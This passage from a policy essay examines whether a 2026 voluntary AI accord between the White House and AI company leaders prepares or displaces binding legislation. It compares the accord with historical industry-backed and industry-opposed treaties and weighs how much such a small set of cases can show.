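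According to Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI*, Zuckerberg and Huang had both played down the danger of runaway AI. Amodei had called for limits on the pace of development 17 days before the lunch, yet he signed a text with none. Anyone who wants everyone to sign quickly has a reason to start with what the least worried person will accept, and here the least worried people were writing the draft.

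Even so, not everyone signed the accord. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch without signing, and Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the leaders of the chipmaker AMD and the data company Palantir did the same. Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution", but it was ready in a week. The companies and the White House put off the difficult details, such as minimum standards for internal controls, and were still working on them in December.

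It would be unfair to blame the companies alone for the missing limit. Trump said on the day of the lunch that he would never stifle AI, so a text written entirely by his officials would probably not have capped training either. It is harder to tell whether companies influenced the Paris Call. The version on the Government of the Netherlands website mentions the Security Council meeting of 23 September, so its drafters were still at work after that date. It justifies clearer liability rules partly as a way to give AI companies "legal certainty for their economic development". That sounds like a concession to industry, but ministers who want investment often say such things unprompted.

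States can also produce weak texts by themselves. Negotiators at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, took from April 2022 to May 2024 to write a binding convention on AI. No company was a party to the convention, which lets each state choose how to apply the rules to private companies and sets no limit on frontier development. McBride and Thierer complain that it offers broad principles with little clarity about how to apply them.

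### Do voluntary deals prepare binding law or displace it?

Speed would matter less if voluntary texts later became law, and it could do harm if they replaced law. TOVALOP did not stop states from adopting a stricter treaty. It filled the gap until enough states had joined the oil pollution treaties, and the tanker owners ended it in February 1997. This worked partly because governments were already negotiating when the owners signed.

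Something similar happened with safety frameworks. Parts of the Seoul promise reappeared in the EU's code of practice and in California law. Legislators could copy an existing document, which was quicker than designing a new one. But they also let companies choose their own thresholds, so the binding version kept the weakest feature of the voluntary one.

Some experimental evidence supports the other side. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), the political scientists Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested how voters, activists and government officials reacted to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Even modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, especially when every company in an industry had joined. People may react differently to AI, which frightens them more than most pollution does. But if they react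 the same way, a weak agreement that every developer signs would do more to displace law than one that only some sign.

The White House Accord offers a partial test, because senators were working on AI bills when the companies signed it. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats asked Johnson in mid-September to delay a recess until Congress had passed safeguards. Early on 29 September, hours before the White House lunch, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled and that senators might not introduce a bill before the November elections.

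Senator Mark Warner tried to pass an AI safety bill anyway, reportedly on the day of the accord. A Republican objection blocked it, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026). The Senate passed two of Warner's other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, so he was probably asking for unanimous consent. Any one senator can block such a request, so the bill could have failed even without the accord.

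The order of events counts against the idea that involving the companies simply displaced legislation. Congress had stalled before the lunch where Zuckerberg sat next to Johnson. The Standard's *AI bosses head to White House as safety pressure builds*, published before the lunch, already described it as all but certain that Congress would pass no comprehensive AI law before the elections, since the House was away until early November.

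The accord may still have made it easier for opponents of regulation to do nothing. Johnson, who as Speaker has great influence over which bills reach a vote in the House, had said the day before that the country did not need to "hyper-regulate" AI. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that after the lunch he promised "steady hands" but no legislation. Trump told reporters that there had been wide agreement on "self-regulation". Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that Vice President Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. All three men already leaned against regulation, and the accord gave them another argument against it.

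It did not persuade everybody. The next day Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said he would introduce a bill to make companies liable when they recklessly design AI agents that cause harm. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes his response to the companies' own proposals: "No to them writing the regulations." Warner promised to keep pushing his bill. Signing did not end the pressure on Nvidia from Congress either, since members of both parties spent November trying to tighten the rules on its chip exports. This is only weak evidence that signing doesn't help a company with Congress, because the accord doesn't cover exports and the scandal over Huang had drawn attention to them.

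In November, Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting another AI bill, the FRONTIER Act, to make it tougher, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would require more reporting of safety incidents, as well as disclosure and audits when companies use AI to help build new models. It would override state laws only where they are less strict. More than two dozen House members had also joined a new cross-party group on AI safety. The audits resemble the outside checks in the accord, so the accord may have made them slightly easier to propose, but Trahan could just as easily have taken the idea from Illinois.

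The elections make it hard to isolate any effect of the accord. By Lau and colleagues' figures, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the new House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 and 67 if everyone votes, so supporters of a binding law would need some Republicans to get past Trump. If a bill reaches his desk, it will be a better test of whether the accord displaces legislation. The accord will have helped to displace a law if he vetoes the bill and cites the companies' new auditors as the reason, but it will have helped to prepare one if Republicans vote for the bill because the companies missed their deadlines.

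### What six cases can show

Negotiators produced a text in all three historical cases where industry backed or wrote the agreement (the Montreal Protocol, the Chemical Weapons Convention and TOVALOP). Industry mostly opposed strict terms in the other three, and only the tobacco convention succeeded. This is weak evidence that industry's attitude affects the outcome, because there are so few cases. Four of the six succeeded, and of the 20 ways to choose three cases from six, four contain only successes. If industry's attitude made no difference, all three industry-backed cases would still succeed by chance one time in five.

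Even that figure is generous, because it assumes a random sample. People remember these cases partly because industry's role in them makes a good story. "Mostly opposed" is also a rough label for the plastics talks, where large companies were on both sides.

Industry support may also be a result of a deal's good prospects, since companies tend to support a limit when it will cost them little or when they think it is coming anyway. DuPont could expect to sell substitutes, and tanker owners could buy insurance. These low costs may explain both why the industries were friendly and why the deals succeeded. Other differences also complicate the comparison between chemical and biological weapons, the best-matched pair. The drug industry was more hostile than the chemical industry, but it also had more valuable secrets and less trade at stake, and it dealt with a different president.

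Even a few cases can disprove a general claim. States adopted the tobacco convention against the companies' wishes, so industry opposition doesn't always block a treaty. The chemical weapons talks took 12 years despite industry support, so that support doesn't guarantee speed. The Montreal Protocol changed what CFC producers made although none of them was a party to it, so a treaty can change companies' products without including them as parties.

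The cases provide much less evidence about what would happen if companies became parties to a restraint agreement. Only TOVALOP bound companies directly, and it had no member states and did not require anyone to produce less. A stronger study would cover every attempt to restrict an industry's product by treaty, including those that never reached a first session, and record the industry's position before talks began. Attempts that fail that early rarely become famous, so a hand-picked set of cases probably understates how often companies stop a treaty before negotiations begin.
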